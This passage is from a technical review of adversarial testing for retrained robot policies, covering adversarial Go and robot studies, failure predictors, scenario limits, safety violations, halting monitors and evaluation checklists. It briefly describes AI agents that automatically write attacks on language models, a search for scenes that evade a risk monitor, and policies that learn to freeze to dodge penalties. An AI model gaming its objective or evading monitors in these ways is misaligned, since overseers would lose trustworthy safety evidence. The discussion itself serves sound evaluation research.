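They retrained the runner against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell to around 10%. If they had tested only against the old blocker, the repair would have looked successful. They then used the same method to train a new blocker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

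The new blocker also beat the original runner, so the tripping weakness existed before retraining, and the first search had found a different weakness. Testers of other robots can check for this by running π₀ in each newly found failure scenario. If π₀ also fails there, retraining probably didn't create the weakness. In this case, the second search needed no special knowledge of the retraining.

Retraining also made the runner worse against a normal blocker. A runner retrained only against the adversarial blocker lost the ability to play against a normal one. Even when retraining included both, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining.

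Go programs give a longer record of attacks and repairs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an adversary that beat KataGo, an open-source program stronger than any human. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures it, because KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is. One author learned to win this way without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from this "cyclic" attack to the training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the original adversary never beat the retrained program. They then trained the adversary further against the new program, using 8% as much computation as the defense had used. It won 92% of games with only a slight variation of its old strategy.

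In another experiment, an adversary and the program took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games. The defense did help when the program examined eight times as many positions per move, and the same adversary then won only 4% of games. But a different adversary, trained with 26% of the program's computation, still won 42% of games when the program examined 128 times as many positions.

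Three of the intermediate programs seemed safer because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. But the last adversary beat all the programs, including these three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three were no more robust than the final program and that the adversaries trained against them had become stuck during training. A loop that stopped at the first weak adversary could have ended at the fifth round.

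The starting point of a search also affected what it found. When Tseng and colleagues started from an adversary that already used the cyclic attack, they found more cyclic attacks. When they started from an earlier version that had not yet learned that attack, one search found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and later loses much more, and another found the cyclic attack again. A robot tester should start some searches from old failures and others from scratch.

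Both studies show that passing against old opponents is weak evidence that a retrained policy is robust. Neither shows that retraining can hide failures from a search, because the same search method kept finding them. The studies may also overstate the danger for other robots, because an opponent that acts throughout a game has many more options than a tester who sets 25 parameters at the start of a rollout.

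### A legged robot that withstood a second search

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built Synthify, searched for failures in four-legged robots. Their adversary is a learned policy that chooses disturbances at every step. This adversary made a simple walking controller fall every time with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, while standard push tests of the same strength produced no falls in 1,000 trials.

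The team then showed that retraining against a restricted search can leave weaknesses outside that search. In the first search, the adversary could push sideways from only one side. The team retrained the controller on those pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push from both sides. The robot fell again, mainly because of pushes from the side excluded from the first search. The original controller may have had the same weakness, so this doesn't show that retraining made anything worse. But an adaptive tester who knew about the restriction would have tried the excluded side first.

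A second controller, which had already worked in caves and mines for the winning team of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, gave a different result. The adversary could change the speed commands, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. No single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but every combination of two did. A tester who searched only one type at a time could therefore have missed these failures.

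Shi and colleagues retrained this controller with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries trained against the retrained controller could not make it fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. It also withstood them on the real robot while an operator added further disturbances, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before. This is the best evidence among these studies that retraining can produce a policy that withstands a new adversarial search.

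The remaining doubt is how much the search depends on the adversary's score. The adversary is rewarded for tilting and shaking the robot and for overloading its motors, and is penalized for every step in which the robot has not failed. It never made the robot fall when Shi and colleagues replaced this score with the negative of the controller's own reward, or when they removed only the penalty. Without the rewards for tilting and shaking, it still succeeded but needed 650 training iterations instead of 240.

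If the retrained robot no longer shakes before it falls, an adversary rewarded for making it shake could miss the remaining falls. Shi and colleagues also changed the weights in the score to find other failures, such as a leg hitting the body or a motor exceeding its limit. Running several of these searches against the retrained controller would make a passing result more convincing.

### Predicting failures from weaker policies

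A good policy may fail so rarely that a search has no failures to guide it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used about 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand. The trained policy fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, so random testing could use as many episodes as training and still find no failure.

One search method learns from earlier versions of the policy, which fail more often. During training, testers record each starting position, the version of the policy and whether it failed. A neural network then learns to estimate f(φ, θ), the probability that version θ fails from starting position φ. To test the final policy, testers draw many random starting positions, run the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat until they find a failure.

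| Task | Random testing | Replay of training failures | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | No failures found | 5 |

Each figure is the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five policies. In the driving task, the replay of old failures found none because the policy had learned to handle all those that could still occur in the test, but random testing showed that it still crashed on other tracks.

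The method assumes that earlier and later policies fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an ideal case:

f(φ, θ) = g(φ) · h(θ)

Here g measures how hard a scenario is, and h measures how unreliable a version of the policy is. As training improves the policy, h falls by the same factor in every scenario, so the hardest scenarios for an early version are still the hardest for the final one. The predictor can learn g from the many failures of early versions. It doesn't need an accurate estimate of h, because h doesn't affect the ranking of scenarios.

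Retraining on failures is meant to change that ranking. Suppose π₀ fails half the time in dim scenes, which make up 10% of Φ, and 5% of the time in cluttered scenes, which make up another 1%. A predictor trained on π₀ learns that dim scenes are ten times as risky. The engineers then repair every dim scene and leave the cluttered ones unchanged. If the search draws 100 scenarios before choosing each one to run, the chance that at least one of them is dim is

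1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

A search guided by the old predictor will run dim scenes almost every time and find no failures. Random testing would find one failure in about 2,000 rollouts, so using the old predictor is worse than using no predictor.

Qi and colleagues measured how much failures shift after retraining. In their system, an AI agent studies a policy's failed rollouts, groups them by type of failure and writes a program to detect each type. It also writes recovery programs, whose successful runs become training data. The table shows how often the detectors classified failed rollouts correctly on three sets of simulated household and tabletop tasks.

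| Benchmark | Original policy | Retrained policy, old detectors | Retrained policy, revised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

After one round of retraining, the old detectors missed or misclassified between 28% and 46% of the failures. Some of these may be old types of failure that now look different. The detectors identify failures in recordings rather than predict them, so this is indirect evidence about predictors. Still, a predictor trained only on the original policy's failures would have encountered the same shift.

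The results for driving are more encouraging: the predictor found failures about 200 times faster than random testing, even though the policies had gone through a form of adversarial training. But the predictor had learned from versions of the policies throughout that training. Engineers who retrain a finished policy once would also need to record rollouts during the retraining and add them to the predictor's data. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the predictor when estimating a failure rate, in case the predictor directs testing to the wrong cases. At worst, this doubles the number of rollouts compared with random testing alone.

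### Whether AI agents can design the search

Designing a new attack for every defense takes skilled work, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) then presented a tool that tries combinations of known attack techniques. The tool partly rediscovered some handcrafted attacks and improved on others, including some that used techniques outside its search space. Its developers still expected people to invent new kinds of attack.

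*AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) measured how well AI agents that write code can break classifier defenses. Existing agents broke none of them. An agent that followed the steps a human researcher would take broke 18 of 24 defenses written like homework exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real research code, which is messier. A year later, in *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote and improved attacks on language models without human involvement, and their algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper recommends this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for any defense.

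These results overturn the conclusion Tramèr and colleagues reached in 2020, but they were right that a fixed procedure can't suit every defense. An AI agent can now read the defense, form a hypothesis, test it and revise the attack, which only people could do in 2020, though people still set the goal and the limits.

People may not be very good at finding a robot policy's failures by hand. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over a simulated robot run by a simple walking controller, using a joystick to push it. Three succeeded, after 4 to 11.5 seconds of pushing on average. A learned adversary under similar restrictions took 1.4 seconds.

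*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an automated adaptive search. In its system, RALLY, an AI agent called Bob writes the policy as a computer program that calls tools for vision and movement. A second agent, Alice, reads the program, studies recordings of its rollouts and builds scenes that should make it fail. If the program locates objects only at the start, for example, Alice can move one halfway through. Alice tries out several scenes and gives Bob one that the policy fails. Bob then revises the program, and the system keeps the new version only if it does better in that scene and no worse in the earlier ones.

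To test how much reading the program helps, Yoo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing scenes on 12 tasks. They measured how well each final policy did in altered scenes that neither agent had seen.

| Source of scenes | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Random scenes | −0.3 points |
| Alice, with recordings only | +2.5 points |
| Alice, with recordings and the program | +14.8 points |

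Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowledge of the policy. The comparison measures the search and the repair together, since a failure helps only if Bob can learn from it. The improvement also carried over to a real robot arm. Success in putting a can in a box rose from 0 to 14 of 20 trials when an object blocked the camera's view, and from 0 to 20 of 20 when the box moved.

Most retrained robot policies are neural networks, which Alice could not read in this way. The version of Alice with only recordings is the closer comparison, and it helped little. But a tester of a neural policy would also have the record of the retraining, which that version of Alice lacked. An agent could use the repaired scenarios and the training data to choose scenes even if it can't interpret the weights. None of these studies tests this. RoboCoEvo uses an AI agent with neural policies, and two rounds raised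 the success rate on RoboTwin from 79% to 93%. However, its agent works from failures in ordinary rollouts and does not design scenes to break the policy. Qi and colleagues also measured the gains on the benchmark's standard test scenes.

RALLY would also need changes before it could serve as a final test. If the policy succeeds in all the scenes that Alice tries in a cycle, the cycle ends without a revision, so a weak Alice would make the policy look finished. Yoo and colleagues also score each scene by how much the policy improves on it:

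U = (1 − s₀) · max(0, s_end − s₀)

Here s₀ is the success rate before Bob works on the scene, and s_end is the rate two cycles later. If the policy always fails in a scene and Bob cannot fix it, both rates are zero and so is U. Once two scenes of the same type score almost nothing, Alice can no longer propose that type. This makes sense for training, but a final test should focus most on the failures that retraining could not fix. Alice's score in that test should therefore count only failures, and the engineers should set the allowed scenes in advance. They already do part of this in RALLY by supplying the guidelines, the range of each parameter and the tools for building scenes.

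## Scenario limits, unavoidable failures and robots that stop

Even a well-designed adaptive search can only find failures within the limits that engineers set, so a policy may pass because those limits are too narrow. Carlini and colleagues argue that every claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a developer can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, and an attacker can refute any claim of robustness by rewriting the classifier's weights.

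The attacker's goal might be to make the robot fail its task, damage something or freeze. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defense except secrets that the developer can easily replace and that nobody can work out by querying the model. The random seeds for a final test meet both conditions, but the record of the retraining doesn't, because the engineers can't replace it without retraining the policy again. The attacker's capabilities are the hardest part to define, because defining them means choosing Φ.

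### What replaces the pixel bound

No single distance can limit changes to a robot scene the way ε limits changes to a picture. Moving a bowl 2 cm may put it out of the arm's reach, while moving it 20 cm elsewhere on the table may make no difference. Carlini and colleagues mention a similar case in malware detection, where an attacker can change a program as much as they like as long as it still works as malware. For robots, engineers usually combine three limits: each parameter must stay within a range, the scene must be physically plausible, and the instruction must still describe the same task.

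Zhao and colleagues enforce the last of these with their repair program. The search also subtracts the squared distance between the original and repaired scenarios from the feedback to CMA-ES, which discourages further invalid proposals. The repair keeps the bowl next to the plate but does not guarantee that the bowl stays in the camera's view.

Goel and colleagues limit changes of shape. Their search drags a few "handle" points on an object's surface while "anchor" points stay fixed, and software bends the rest smoothly. An optional limit τ applies to the average displacement of the M handles:

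(1/M) Σ ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ τ

If a proposed shape exceeds the limit, the search shrinks all the displacements by the same factor. The table shows the largest drop in success that the search found, relative to success on the original shape.

| Task | No displacement limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Opening drawers | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 74.0% | 60.9% |
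| Inserting a plug, policy with a 3D scan | 71.7% | 43.4% |

A tighter limit makes any policy look more robust, so two results are comparable only if they use the same τ. A limit on the average also allows large local changes. With five handles and a τ of 2 mm, one handle can move 10 mm if the others stay still.

A shape that looks plausible may still make the task impossible. Goel and colleagues built on an existing shape-editing method but left out the step that uses an image model to make results look natural. On a USB plug, the method distorted the connector about 60 times as much with this step as without it, even though anchor points were supposed to hold the connector in place. A plug with a distorted connector might not fit any socket, in which case the robot's failure would be no evidence about the policy.

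### Passing because of the choice of Φ

If the training search and the fresh search both vary only the objects' positions, a pass is no evidence that the policy can handle changes in lighting or camera angle. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing classifiers that are meant to be generally robust on rotated, corrupted and noisy images, and warn developers not to train on those tests. Robot engineers could likewise hold one group of parameters, such as lighting, fixed during retraining and vary it in the final test.

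Engineers can also narrow Φ after testing. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated limits may be useful research but does not break the defense. This rule protects engineers from unfair tests, but it also gives them a reason to narrow Φ. If π₁ fails in dim light and they then remove dim light from Φ, J_max falls even though the policy has not changed. Removing it is legitimate only if they also keep the robot from working in dim light. Any comparison with π₀ has to use the new Φ for both policies.

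A validity filter can unintentionally have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues, for example, exclude scenarios in which all four rollouts fail. The more often a policy fails in a scenario, the more likely this filter is to remove that scenario from the test. If the policy fails 95% of the time, the chance of removal is 0.95⁴, or 81%.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a similar problem in formal verification. No controller can stop a moving car if an obstacle appears right in front of it, so a proof of safety has to assume enough room to brake. The paper shows that engineers can prove a faulty controller safe if they write such assumptions in ways that let the environment adapt to the controller, or that exclude the cases where the controller is at fault.

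Engineers can easily make the same mistake in a simulator. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 meters to stop from 10 m/s and 40 meters from 20 m/s. If a filter removes every obstacle closer than the car's braking distance, an obstacle 25 meters away stays in the test for the slow car but is removed for the fast one. A policy that learned to speed would face an easier test. The filter should use a speed fixed in advance, such as the speed limit.

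### Failures that no policy could avoid

One check on attacks against classifiers is that an attack without a bound should always succeed. This check is less useful for robots because a search can pass it by switching off the lights or moving the bowl out of reach. Random sampling over wide enough ranges can also find these failures, so passing the check does not show that the search can find subtler ones. A search that can't make the robot fail even without limits is still broken.

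To learn about a policy from its failure, the tester has to know whether another policy could have succeeded. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues studied this for a self-driving car's planner, which chooses the car's movements, in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020). After a simulated collision, they rewound the simulation by a driver's reaction time and resumed it with a different planner. They also reran the other cars' policies so that those cars could respond to the new behavior.

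One replacement is the same planner with different settings. If it avoids the collision, the new settings are also a possible repair. The other is a separate, cautious policy. Nishiyama and colleagues point out that braking as hard as possible can cause a rear-end crash, so their cautious policy instead estimates the probability of a crash for each possible action, assuming that the car follows some baseline policy afterward, and takes the action with the lowest probability. This policy exposed avoidable collisions even when the baseline acted at random.

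If the replacement succeeds, the collision was avoidable, but a failure doesn't prove it was unavoidable, because the replacement may not have been good enough. The short rewind can also make a collision caused by bad driving look unavoidable. A car that speeds toward a blind junction may be unable to avoid a crash one second beforehand, although a slower car would never have been in danger. Nishiyama and colleagues keep the rewind short because a longer one could change the whole course of events. A tester could run the reference policy twice, once from the last second and once from the start.

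If π₀ ever completed a scenario, the scenario is solvable, so an old success can serve the same purpose as a reference policy. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends differential testing, which runs successive versions of a system on the same inputs, to find what an update has made worse. A later success can also show that a scenario is solvable. Goel and colleagues' retrained policies usually inserted the deformed plugs, so the original failures were avoidable.

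*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) builds the comparison into the search. Its differential version runs the tested system and a baseline in two parallel simulators and searches for the most likely events that make only the tested system fail. With π₀ as the baseline, the search finds scenarios that π₀ could handle and π₁ can't. But it excludes scenarios where both fail, so finding weaknesses that the retraining left in place requires comparing π₁ with something other than π₀.

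A reference controller is also useful when the tester measures how far a scenario can move from the default before each policy starts to fail. Carlini and colleagues advise a similar measurement for unbounded attacks. Suppose π₀ starts to fail when the light drops to 50% of normal, π₁ at 30% and a reference controller at 10%. The retraining has helped, and π₁'s failures between 10% and 30% are avoidable. Below 10%, the tester can't tell whether a failure is avoidable.

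### Completing the task and doing damage

A robot can cause harm while completing its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by adding one object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, to an ordinary scene and leaving the instruction unchanged. It defines each safety violation as a condition that the simulator can check: a single event (the robot hits the bottle), a repeated one (it knocks a bowl more than three times) or a sequence (it turns on the stove and puts a book on it).

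The search runs the policy, finds the point where the gripper came closest to the added object, and moves the object about 1 cm toward that point. For violations that involve grasping, it uses the nearest point where the gripper closed. It repeats this until the violation occurs, up to ten times. The table shows, in percent, how the rollouts ended for three of the six policies.

| Policy | Violation, task completed | Violation, task only attempted | Violation, no contact with task objects | No violation |
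|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36.12 | 25.34 | 3.41 | 35.13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 46.80 | 40.72 | 3.02 | 9.46 |
| π0.5 | 63.59 | 29.46 | 2.41 | 4.55 |

Task failure is a poor measure of safety. A search that scored only task failure would count nearly two thirds of π0.5's rollouts as passes. A policy can also fail the task without violating safety. When Zhang and colleagues blacked out patches of the camera image in ordinary scenes, success fell from 94.2% to 31.1%, but violations rose only from 0.5% to 3.8%.

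OpenVLA caused the fewest violations, but it is also the weakest of the six policies, with 76.5% success in ordinary scenes compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. A low violation rate may only reflect a lack of skill, because a robot that fails to pick up the knife can't misuse it.

Zhang and colleagues had people check that each scenario still allowed a safe way to complete the task, which is weaker evidence than a controller completing it safely. In three scenarios, where the danger was a mug or a drink on a hot stove, none of the six policies completed the task in any of 180 rollouts. They attribute this to the added object diverting the policies. That may be right, but a single success by a reference controller would show that the task could still be completed. The violations were avoidable either way, because the robot could have left the mug alone.

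### Policies that stop

A robot is least likely to knock over a bottle if it stays away from it, so a policy retrained with penalties only for collisions may learn to slow down or freeze. A search that counts only collisions will then find no failures. A monitor that halts the robot or calls for a human can produce the same result.

Zhang and colleagues built such a monitor for the policy π0. It is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations and outputs a risk score at each step, and the robot halts when the score exceeds a threshold. On tasks the monitor was trained on, violations fell from 90.9% to 31.4%, and success in ordinary scenes dropped by about 4 points. On two new tasks, violations fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and success in ordinary scenes dropped by 10 points.

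These are large improvements, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the monitored robot completed its task in the dangerous scenes. They also don't report a new search against the policy and monitor together, which would look for scenes where the risk score stays low until it is too late to stop.

Some classifiers similarly refuse to label pictures that look suspicious. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy on ordinary pictures against the refusal threshold. They add that refusal is not always acceptable, since some applications need an answer even for noisy pictures. A robot, for example, might reasonably stop in complete darkness but not every evening at dusk.

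For a robot, the tester should count every combination of outcomes. These invented results show why:

| Outcome of 100 rollouts | π₀ | π₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no violation | 60 | 55 |
| Task completed, violation | 20 | 2 |
| Stopped or ran out of time, no violation | 5 | 40 |
| Task not completed, violation | 15 | 3 |

Violations fell from 35 to 5, but mostly because the robot stops, and it now completes the task safely less often than before. That trade may be worth making for a robot that handles knives but not for one that sorts laundry.

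If the policy has a monitor, the tester can repeat this count at several thresholds and plot safe successes against violations. At the strictest threshold the robot never moves, so both are zero. As the threshold loosens, the robot completes more tasks and usually causes more violations. The tester should draw this curve for π₀ as well, with the same kind of monitor. If π₀ with a stricter threshold does as well as π₁, a more cautious monitor could have provided the same benefit without retraining. The engineers must choose their threshold before the final search, because otherwise they can tighten it until the search finds no violations.

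Stopping can itself be dangerous. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenes, a robot tried to open a drawer blocked by another open drawer. The robot barely moved, but it pressed against the obstacle with more than 100 newtons of force. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews fail-safe strategies for self-driving cars, where the right response depends on what has gone wrong. Before handing over control, some of the systems it covers estimate whether the driver can take over safely. The review describes supervising such strategies as an open problem. A simulation should therefore keep running after a stop or handover, and a handover should count as safe only if a person could have taken control in time.

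### Worst case or failure probability

One objection to this approach is that nobody arranges a kitchen to defeat a robot. The robot meets scenarios only as often as they occur, so its owner should care about the probability of failure more than about one contrived scene. Fixing the failure in that scene may even do harm if the robot then succeeds less often in ordinary ones. Carlini and colleagues accept a version of this argument for classifiers, writing that any loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm. They also note that few people have a financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

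The usual reply is that rare failures add up and that random testing misses them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. The manufacturer would need at least 100 million miles of random testing to show that the car is worth using. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a thousand robots like it, each running a thousand episodes a day, would together fall about nine times a day. A search that finds such falls quickly is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about the probability of failure.

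A search can also help to estimate that probability. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution Q that favors likely failures, and corrects for the bias by weighting each result:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = P(φᵢ)/Q(φᵢ)

P is the distribution of scenarios in normal use, and cᵢ is 1 if rollout i fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose dim scenes make up 1% of normal use, and the policy fails in 10% of them and nowhere else. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random rollouts produce one failure on average, too few for a useful estimate. If half the scenes drawn from Q are dim, 1,000 rollouts produce about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 · 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%, with a standard error about a seventh as large.

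This estimate is right on average for any Q that gives every possible failure some chance. Uesato and colleagues show that the Q with the most precise estimate weights P by the square root of each scenario's failure probability. But a Q based on an old policy's failures may almost never draw the scenarios where the new policy fails. Most samples will then contain none of those failures, and the estimate will usually be too low.

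The objection is therefore right about how to judge a robot for ordinary use, but it does not make searching unnecessary. The worst case matters in its own right if a single failure would be intolerable, if someone might really attack the robot, or if nobody knows what P will be. The last is common, since robots move to new homes and factories. Each kind of test answers a different question:

| Question | Test |
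|---|---|
| How often will the robot fail in normal use? | Random scenarios from the expected distribution |
| How often does a rare failure occur? | Weighted sampling that favors likely failures |
| Does the policy fail anywhere in Φ? | Adaptive search, which can prove that it does but not that it doesn't |
| Which failure is most likely to happen? | Adaptive stress testing |
| What did the retraining break? | Differential search with π₀ as the baseline |
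| Could another policy have avoided this failure? | A rerun with a reference controller |
| Is the robot safe only because it stops? | Successes, violations and stops at several thresholds |

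## Checking that a failed search could have found something

When one of these tests finds no failures, the tester still has to check that it could have found some.

### The 2019 checklist

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating classifier defenses. Its three tiers cover severe flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness, common pitfalls that can hide a weak defense, and special cases that matter for fewer defenses. They included each item because they knew of several broken defenses whose flawed evaluations it would have exposed.

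They also warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy all of them, while Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, does not. The first item on the list is a reminder not to follow the list mindlessly. Later, Croce and Hein found that papers that tried to follow the guidelines could still overestimate robustness, and Popovic and colleagues showed the same for the shorter list of five warning signs.

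The table shows how the main items apply to a retrained robot policy.

| Tier | Item for classifiers | Carries over? | For a retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | State a threat model | Changed | Φ replaces the perturbation bound |
| | Use adaptive attacks | Changed | The tester works from the record of the retraining |
| | Release the model and code | Unchanged | |
| | Report accuracy without an attack | Unchanged | |
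| | Check that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | No counterpart | Searches without gradients have no one-step version |
| | Plot attack success against the bound | Changed | Widen the parameter ranges in stages |
| | Report every attack's settings | Unchanged | |
| Common pitfalls | Use attacks that differ in kind | Unchanged | |
| | Add attacks without gradients | Changed | Most searches already work this way, so add one that uses only pass or fail |
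| | Attack a substitute model | Changed | Try other policies' failures on π₁ |
| | Average over randomness | Changed | The simulator may be random too |
| | Approximate non-differentiable parts | Changed | Only for searches that use gradients |
| | Check that the attack has converged | Unchanged | |
| | Test broader kinds of change | Changed | Vary parameters that the retraining held fixed |
| Special cases | Try to prove robustness | No counterpart | Proofs cannot yet handle large policies |
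| | Try random noise | Changed | Random scenarios are a much stronger baseline |
| | Try both targeted and untargeted attacks | Changed | Search for each kind of failure separately |
| | Attack a similar model without the defense | Changed | Search π₀ |
| | Test new attacks on models known to be weak | Changed | Plant failures in the policy |
| | Take the worst result over all attacks for each picture | Changed | Take the highest score over all searches for each task |
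| | Try domains other than images | No counterpart | The claim covers only the tasks in Φ |

### Plotting results against the budget

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of steps and checking that the curve levels off. They also suggest doubling the number of steps, which should not produce more adversarial examples if the attack has converged. The number of steps needed varies widely. With common settings on CIFAR-10, white-box attacks usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, but attacking one defense took a million.

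*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes what can happen without this check. The developers of one defense, a group of classifiers that vote, had tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 48% under that attack but fell to 0% with 100 steps.

For a robot, the tester can plot the number of different failures found against the number of rollouts. If the curve is still rising at the end, more failures probably remain. A search that finds no failures gives a flat line at zero, so the tester should also plot B(n), the highest score among the first n scenarios. Pintor and colleagues measure whether such a curve has leveled off. Adapted to a score that the search tries to raise, their formula is

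D = (B(n) − B(n − k)) / (B(n) − B(1))

D is the share of the total improvement that came in the last k scenarios. Suppose the highest score starts at 0.05, reaches 0.30 after 720 scenarios and ends at 0.35 after 800. Then D = 0.05/0.30, or 17%, for the last tenth of the search. Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if D is 1% or more over its last ten steps, so by a similar standard this search stopped far too early.

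The falsification competitions show how much the simulation budget can matter. In 2025, the tool FReaK tested a requirement on the distance between the last two of five cars driving in a line. It found a violation in all ten searches, but Khandait and colleagues report that the median search took 1,201 simulations. With a limit of 750, at least half of those searches would have found nothing.

A flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD tends to level off below the highest loss it could reach, whatever its step size. Their own version of PGD explores for longer when it is given more steps at the start, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. Someone testing a robot policy should therefore double the budget by running a new search, twice as long, from a new starting point. By the end of an ordinary CMA-ES run, the distribution has often narrowed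 to a small part of Φ, so continuing from there mostly tests the same scenes again.

### Comparing with random sampling

Testers should run a random search alongside every directed search, with the same number of rollouts. For images, random sampling is a weak baseline, even with the few hundred thousand samples that Carlini and colleagues suggest.

Random sampling is much stronger when a scenario has few parameters. Suppose a policy fails only when each of d parameters is in a particular fifth of its range. Failures then fill 0.2^d of Φ, and random sampling needs 1/0.2^d scenarios on average to find one:

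| Parameters involved in the failure | Share of Φ | Average number of random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 25 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | About 10 million |

Only the parameters involved in the failure matter. The bowl task has 25, but if the robot drops the bowl whenever the light is dim and the camera is low, only two matter and the first row applies. A directed search that fails to beat random sampling on such a failure may still be working properly. But if random sampling finds failures and the directed search finds none, the directed search has a problem, and its result is not evidence that the policy is safe.

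### Running the search on the old policy

The same search, with the same settings, should find failures in π₀. If it doesn't, the tester has probably made a mistake, such as reading the score with the wrong sign. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which the tester removes the defense from a classifier and confirms that the attack now works.

This check is fairly easy to pass, because π₀ may fail so often that even a poor search finds something. A harder version runs the search on copies of the policy saved during retraining. Carlini and colleagues suggest weakening a defense by changing one of its settings, to confirm that attacks then succeed. The saved copies similarly range from weak to strong. If the search finds 150 failures in the first copy, 40 in the second, 6 in the third and none in π₁, it can evidently find failures when they are fairly rare. If the number found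 drops from 150 to none between two copies that fail almost equally often in random scenarios, the search has probably stalled.

### Using searches that differ in kind

Carlini and colleagues point out that running two nearly identical attacks adds little. For example, CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method both follow the highest scores, so the same misleading score can make both fail. It would be better to combine either method with random sampling or a search along the boundary between passing and failing.

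The competitions give the best evidence of how much searches differ, although they test models of control systems instead of retrained robot policies. Each tool gets ten searches per requirement, each with up to 1,500 simulations. The table shows how many of the ten searches found a violation in 2026, for three requirements with a fixed input format.

| Search | Car stays below 120 | Car stays below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays low | Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds |
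|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| ATheNA | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| ForeSee | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ConBO-LS | 5 | 6 | 10 |

ForeSee breaks a requirement into parts and searches them with CMA-ES. It did well on both car requirements but never found a violation by the pacemaker, although random sampling found one in six searches. Random sampling was as good as any tool on the second car requirement but useless on the first. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage on the car because it divides its 1,500 simulations among all ten of the car's requirements.

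GLLMPro, a new tool, uses a language model to choose the next inputs to try. On the first requirement, it found a violation in the first simulation of each of its ten searches. The language model is given the requirement and the input names, "throttle" and "brake", which probably led it to try full throttle to make the car go fast. ATheNA found no violation, although its developers had given it a similar hint by writing a score that rewards high throttle and little braking. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because no tool was clearly better than all the others.

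Whether a system appears safe can depend on which tools test it. In one simulated system, a neural network controls the pressure in a steam condenser. Khandait and colleagues report that in 2025, when tools could choose the format of the inputs, FReaK found a violation of the system's requirement in all ten searches, after 45 simulations on average. The five other tools that tried found none. FReaK builds a simplified model of the system, calculates which input comes closest to a violation in that model, tries the input on the original system and updates the model with the result. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no tool found a violation that year, so someone who saw only those results might have concluded that the controller was safe.

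Averages can mislead too, because the competition counts only successful searches when it averages the number of simulations. On a requirement that five cars keep their distance, ATheNA needed 47 simulations on average and random sampling needed 397. But ATheNA succeeded in only three of ten searches, while random sampling succeeded in six.

### Checking the failures that a search reports

Participants in the competition submit the inputs that caused each violation, and an organizer reruns them with a separate program. The program checks that the inputs are within the allowed ranges, that they violate the requirement, and that the reported robustness value agrees with the result.

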